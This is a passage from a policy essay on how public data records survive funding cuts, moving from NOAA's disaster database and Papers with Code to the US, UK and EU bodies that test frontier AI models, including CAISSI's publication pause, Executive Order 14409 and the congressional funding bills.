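The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a database of US storms, droughts, fires and other weather disasters that each caused at least $1 billion of damage, after adjusting for inflation. It listed 403 between 1980 and 2024, according to an article posted by Senator Welch's office (2025). Insurers and the scientists who wrote the government's climate assessment used it.

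Adam Smith, who had led the work for more than a decade, told Bloomberg in an interview republished by Carrier Management (2025) that he left NOAA in April 2025 after pressure to stop the work. NOAA ended updates in May, while the Trump administration was cutting back climate research more broadly, but the old pages stayed online.

Climate Central, a non-profit that studies and explains climate change, hired Smith and relaunched the database on 22 October. Updates had stopped for only about five months. The new version has the full archive since 1980 and uses the same published method, according to Climate Central (2025). By March 2026, Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* listed 431 disasters that cost more than $3.1 trillion in total.

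The revival may be incomplete because NOAA had used some data that, Good Morning America reported, organisations outside government couldn't get. The same method can give different results with different data. Climate Central could check for this by recalculating a few disasters from before 2025, using only the sources it has now, and comparing the results with NOAA's. The new host may also persuade fewer people, because a politician who doubts the importance of climate change can dismiss figures from a climate group more easily than figures from a government agency, even if the same scientist produced both. Senate Democrats have proposed bringing the database back into government.

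### Papers with Code

AI research has already lost one shared record of test results, Papers with Code. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started the site in 2018 to help people find AI research and the software behind it. Researchers added their own papers, and the site ranked models by their scores on each benchmark. It had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards when Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019, according to Coursera.

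Meta closed Papers with Code on 24 July 2025. Some users seem to have found out when their bookmarks took them to GitHub. An open licence let anyone copy and build on the data, and the last public snapshot is still on GitHub. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API Reference* (2026), from a site intended to replace Papers with Code, confirms that nobody updates that snapshot.

The day after the closure, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced a partnership with Meta to build a replacement. Almost a year later, its employee Niels Rogge was still working on a revival, according to *Reviving Papers with Code*, which Rogge wrote under the name nielz_r. AI agents read papers and build the leaderboards, and Rogge was checking the results alone for the time being. Agents can read papers far faster than one person can check the results, so the new site could soon develop a backlog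 like the one at NIST's vulnerability database.

### Copies, licences, funders and laws

| Database | Public warning | Copies elsewhere | Free to reuse | Second main funder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity database | Little | Original data at other agencies | Mostly | None known | Central search lost |
| Guideline Clearinghouse | 12 weeks | One volunteer's copy | Partly | None known | Free updates ended |
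| National Vulnerability Database | None | Many users' downloads | Yes | CISA, until 2023 | Open but incomplete |
| CVE list | 1 day | Many | Yes | None | Continued without a break |
| NOAA disaster database | Little | NOAA's old pages, then Climate Central | Mostly | None known | Revived after 5 months |
| Papers with Code | Little or none | Public snapshot | Yes | None | Old data saved, revival under way |

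Copies and open licences saved most of the old data, but keeping the databases up to date required people who knew the work. The disaster database recovered fastest because its lead scientist moved with it and a small team could do the job. Nobody could have revived the National Vulnerability Database this way, since one new employer would have needed to hire a team of analysts and pay for millions of dollars of work a year.

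The vulnerability database had a second funder, but it still lost half its money at once when CISA left. A platform that depends on two large funders should therefore ask each to give at least a year's notice before leaving.

No law seems to have named any of the six. NIST argues that several statutes together oblige it to run something like the vulnerability database, and one does require it to rate the severity of flaws in open-source software. The inspector general replies that none of them mentions the database or specifies what results it must produce. These duties may have helped keep the site open, but they didn't prevent the backlog. A law would be more useful if it also set a measurable standard, such as a maximum waiting time, and required the agency to tell Congress when it lacked the money to meet that standard.

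### The next queue at NIST

NIST's AI testing platform, AITE, is still too small to have a backlog. That makes this a good time to plan for one.

AITE's workload could grow faster than the vulnerability database's because each model may need a run on every test. A hundred tests and 50 models would require 5,000 runs, and doubling both numbers would require 20,000. Computers can do most of this work, but people still have to check new datasets, get unfamiliar models working and investigate strange results.

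Suppose NIST's staff can handle 40 models a month. Thirty arrive this month, and the number grows by 5% a month:

| Months from now | New models that month | Models waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 0 |
| 12 | 54 | 47 |
| 18 | 72 | 192 |

The queue grows from about five weeks long after a year to almost five months long six months later. At month 12, managers might reasonably think that a little overtime would clear it. If they start training extra staff then, and training takes six months as it did for the vulnerability analysts, the new staff will be ready just as the queue reaches 192. A model like GLM-5.2 that joined the queue at that point would get its score long after its developer had replaced it.

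NIST should therefore decide whether to add staff based on the growth in submissions, before a backlog forms. It should also start replacing any contractor at least 18 months before the contract ends. Each contract should include an option to extend it if the new one is late, like the option CISA used in a single evening to keep the CVE list running.

AITE will also need priorities, because it currently takes models in order of arrival, which is fair only while there are few of them. At 40 a month, testing the 22,235 models in Every Eval Ever would take 46 years. NIST could first test the most widely used models and those that government agencies plan to buy, and tell other developers straight away that their models haven't been scheduled. It could keep four of the 40 monthly places for models chosen by lottery, so that small developers still have a chance and large ones can't fill every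 place.

NIST should **check submissions** before they enter the queue. AI can generate test datasets as easily as it generated those 54 false flaws, and a developer can submit dozens of slightly different versions of one model. Software could reject incomplete files and near-duplicates. For each new dataset, an expert could then check a small sample of the answers before NIST tests any models on it.

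Publishing figures on the queue would help outsiders notice trouble early. For at least four months in 2025, the vulnerability database's online dashboard gave wrong figures for the flaws it had received and those its analysts were working on. AITE could publish the number of models waiting, the typical wait and the number tested each month. NIST could also have a standing rule that if the wait passed a limit such as 30 days, it would stop accepting new tests until it had caught up.

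AITE also needs its own budget line. NIST's managers have to rescue a vulnerability database whose workload grows every month, and they could easily take money or staff from a small testing platform to do it. The reverse is also possible, since AI testing is newer and gets more political attention. Separate budgets would at least force NIST to disclose when it moved money between the two.

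## The US and UK government institutes that test AI

NIST's centre for testing advanced AI is older than AITE and has been less stable. It has had three names since 2023. No act of Congress established it, so each administration has been free to rewrite its instructions.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe AI. In August 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST would get each company's major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements didn't provide for public reports on the tests and didn't cover every leading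 developer.

A measurement agency has little expertise in nuclear or biological weapons, so in November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce called TRAINS with agencies that have that expertise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the NIH and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories.

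President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The institute continued, because a department can run an office without an executive order, but the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could now decide its purpose. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay within NIST and become industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025).

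The third name came from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The day after the signing, NIST revised its main web page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

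Little changed besides the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the first tasks on the 2025 list, which SSTI reprinted, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, now CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision, supporting an executive order | Commerce Department decision |
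| Main tasks | Test models for risks to national security and public safety; write guidance | Test US and foreign models, mainly for hacking and weapons risks; write voluntary standards; resist foreign rules that burden US companies |
| Money from Congress | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Announced agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | The same two, renegotiated, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |

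The last of CAISI's tasks listed on NIST's page is to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards", which fits poorly with the others. The same staff compare American models with Chinese ones. Their measurements may be fair, but a foreign reader has a reason to doubt them that a user of the PDB doesn't have.

### What the centre tested before June 2026

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see capabilities that safeguards might otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

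Few outsiders get such good access, but little of the resulting information reached the public. NIST's list of the centre's publications shows only a handful of model assessments. Those from its first year as CAISI mostly covered Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, and several DeepSeek models. American models were included mainly for comparison.

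An innocent explanation is that anyone can download these Chinese models, so CAISI needed nobody's permission to test them and had no company secrets to protect. Even so, the public learns about the faults of Chinese models in detail and much less about those of American ones. ClinicalTrials.gov would be similarly lopsided if it published full results only for foreign drugs.

CAISI had also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, evaluate AI models during procurement. This could lead to a purchasing rule that requires developers to deposit their results, although so far it is only an agreement between the two agencies.

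### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies the lead on testing AI models for hacking ability. The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a classified benchmarking process within 60 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). They had to consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who would act through NIST's director.

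The process would measure how well a model can hack and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models count, after consulting specified officials, none of whom are from NIST.

The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order says explicitly that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

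The Congressional Research Service found that the order didn't define "covered frontier model", provided no new money and didn't make clear which organisation should do the technical work. It also found that a major developer could decline to take part. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. NIST and CISA had earlier made the mistake of duplicating work on software flaws.

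### The pause in publication

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House didn't confirm the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its results within government.

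The security case for a pause is serious. Officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report could show criminals which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of software, or which requests get past a model's safeguards. It could also reveal test questions. Developers may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if they know that nobody will publish the test results.

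These are good reasons to withhold some details, but a report can give a model's overall scores without describing a working attack. US secrecy couldn't keep the subject private anyway. According to CEPA, a think tank, the UK's institute had already published its own evaluation of Mythos, within a week of Anthropic deciding not to release the model generally. The Congressional Research Service adds that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal computer systems would make those systems a target.

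Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA had valuable expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's report on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them. He asked the administration to permit publication "to the extent possible", which would still allow dangerous details to be withheld.

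The order lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered, and directs the agencies together to share their assessments "as appropriate". Budd also thought it let the director decide when to share results with developers and researchers, but the wording is looser than that. Under either reading, the order doesn't require anyone to tell the public the results.

Other critics distrusted the administration more broadly. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in federal oversight of AI. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". A testing centre's bad score for an Anthropic model would be easier to believe if officials in such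 a dispute couldn't direct the centre.

### What came out afterwards

The pause was partial. On 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It later published one of GLM-5.3. It also published an account of a joint exercise with the British institute, advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

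NIST as a whole also kept writing guidance. In August it issued a draft method for organisations that want to design their own AI tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported. The Associated Press's statement in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research was therefore too sweeping. The main gap has been in reports devoted to American models, which were already few before June.

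The GLM-5.2 assessment is a good example of what the public would lose in a complete halt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages and gives a standard error for nearly every score:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, public: attacking the software inside a web browser | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, public: repairing programs | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
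| PortBench, private: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software skills, and 36 points behind on PortBench, a private one. Contamination of the public test could explain some of this difference. But PortBench also tests a different skill, and models already near the top of SWE-bench Verified have little room to pull ahead. The private test was still valuable, because a reader with only the public scores would have thought the two models almost equal.

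CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, after first reproducing two of the company's published results to check its setup. It also acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because its instructions, software and length limits are different. Another laboratory can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests, but it can't do the same for the American models because CAISI tested versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get.

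The report is hard to reconcile with a strict security rule. It includes hacking scores for Mythos, one of the models behind the pause, and the finding that GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an attack. Criminals could have learned this by downloading GLM-5.2, so publishing the finding probably did more to warn defenders than to help attackers.

CAISI finished its evaluation of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later, which is fast for a government agency. But Z.ai released a newer model just 28 days after that.

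Three days after the release, the Commerce Department confirmed that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he had held the job for three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. A department official said everyone had understood that Fall's appointment was interim. There is no good evidence that he left because of the pause. But an acting director who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to argue for the centre, and other agencies were already taking over part of its work.

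### Money and the bills in Congress

Congress funds most agencies in two steps. An authorisation law establishes a programme, lists its duties and often caps its funding. An appropriation law then provides the money, usually for one year. The testing centre has had an appropriation but no authorisation law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, so NIST may spend less.

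That is about what the PDB's US centre receives each year. If a new test costs $2 million, as in the earlier example, the money would pay for five tests and leave nothing for running them on new models or keeping the results. The centre can do more with the money because TRAINS members lend it experts and laboratories, but the members can withdraw them.

Two proposals would provide the missing authorisation:

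| | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised spending | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 |
| Total | $120 million | $300 million |
| Centre's name | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Status | Approved in committee in June 2026; not yet law | Discussion draft; its auditing rules became the FRONTIER Act in July |

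The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored both proposals, called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman promised to settle the amount later. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Like the READ Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law.

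Neither figure is guaranteed. If H.R. 9363 became law and Congress then appropriated $10 million again, the centre would have the same $10 million but more to do, because the committee added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that carry out AI research. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the Great American AI Act would give the centre an even longer list of tasks: testing American and foreign systems, cataloguing other people's tests and checking how well they work, and helping to build shared test facilities with allies. The National Vulnerability Database shows the effects of a growing workload without growing funding.

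A law would still be worth having, because it would prevent a commerce secretary from closing the centre or changing its purpose alone. It might do less to protect publication. An early text of the centre's duties from the House Science Committee (2026) covers security measures and voluntary agreements with developers, which the centre could carry out without publishing any scores. Congress could prevent another pause by requiring the centre to publish its unclassified results within, say, 30 days of finishing a test, and to tell Congress whenever it withholds one.

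### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the Americans, and also dropped "safety" from the name in 2025, making it the AI Security Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute either. In November 2024 the minister then responsible promised a law to make it an independent public body, but it has remained inside the ministry.

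The UK institute has put its funding at about £66 million a year, roughly eight times the American centre's ceiling. The comparison isn't exact, because the British figure covers research grants and other work besides testing, and the American one leaves out help from other agencies. In 2025 the UK government set its ministries' day-to-day budgets up to spring 2029, so the institute doesn't depend on a separate vote every autumn, though ministers can still move money within a department.

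In an opinion piece for CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández says that the institute has tested more than 30 leading models and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, British testers found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Google sponsors Granados Hernández's fellowship, and the institute tests Google's models, which is a reason for some caution about her praise. But she also says that the institute can't force a company to do anything.

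The institute's most useful contribution to other testers may be Inspect, its free testing software. Its staff maintain Inspect with the outside group Meridian Labs, and volunteers have added many of its tests. CAISI used Inspect for parts of its GLM-5.2 assessment, including a new version of ExploitBench. Using the same program makes the two countries' results easier to compare, much as a shared submission system did for the PDB's centres.

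Anyone may copy and change Inspect under its licence, so it would survive if the British government stopped supporting it, though somebody would still have to keep it working with new models. Inspect makes the institute's methods public, but not its findings. The institute decides which results to publish, and it has to leave out whatever a company or the security services have given it in confidence.

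The UK institute's position inside a ministry is a weakness because the same department tries to attract AI companies to Britain. A minister negotiating a large investment with a company might not welcome a harsh report about its newest model. An easy improvement would be an outside committee, like the PDB's, that reviews a sample of unpublished evaluations each year and reports whether the institute had good reasons for holding them back.

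### The international network and the EU's AI Office

The two institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to CEPA's article, the founding members were the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya, Australia and the European Union. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

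The network publishes advice on testing but doesn't test models itself, though its members can check one another's work. Japan's institute published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026 and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISSI had examined the same model. If both institutes published their logs in one format, anyone could see where they agreed, and a government that wanted to hide a result would have to persuade another government to hide it too.

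At present this works mainly for models that anyone can download. Developers choose which institutes may test their unreleased models. CEPA reports that the British institute was the only one outside the United States to get access to Mythos.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, doesn't have to rely on developers' goodwill because it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and give the office documents on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to models for testing and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with ClinicalTrials.gov, the effect of the rules will depend largely on whether officials impose the fines.

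### How the institutes compare with long-lived databases

| | CAISSI | Classified US process | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure money | Poor: small yearly sums | Unclear: no new money, but large agencies run it | Fair: larger budget, planned for several years | Good: part of the Commission, with duties in law |
| Rules for submission | Poor: voluntary | Poor: voluntary | Poor: voluntary | Good: compulsory, but too new to have been tested much |
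| Checked results | Good for the few it publishes | Outsiders can't tell | Good methods, but many results stay private | Too early to tell |
| Independence | Poor: officials can stop publication | Poor: the NSA's director decides | Fair: under a minister, though outside US control | Fair: under the Commission, though courts can review its decisions |
| Ability to hand over | Fair: shared software, but agreements may not transfer | Poor: classified records | Fair: open software, but confidential results | Poor: only the Commission has its legal powers |

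CAISSI does best on checking, where a few capable staff can make up for a lack of money or legal protection. The PDB also had good scientists and voluntary submissions in its early years, but it received only a few structures a year and published all of them.

The US institute has a lower rating for independence than the British one, mainly because of the instruction that officials in Washington gave it in June. No law would prevent a British minister from giving the same instruction, but as far as outsiders know, no minister has used this power.

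The ratings for handover matter most in the United States, where part of the testing is already moving. CAISSI and the NSA have worked together in TRAINS since 2024, so the NSA's staff could learn the tests from the people who wrote them, as NCBI's staff did from Los Alamos. Moving the public record is harder. According to its page, CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations, and their scores can go into an open archive. If the NSA repeats a test in a classified facility, the new score may never be added to that archive, and people without a clearance would see no further results in the series. The two agencies could keep the public series going by agreeing on a few harmless tests that CAISSI will run on every covered model and publish under its own name.
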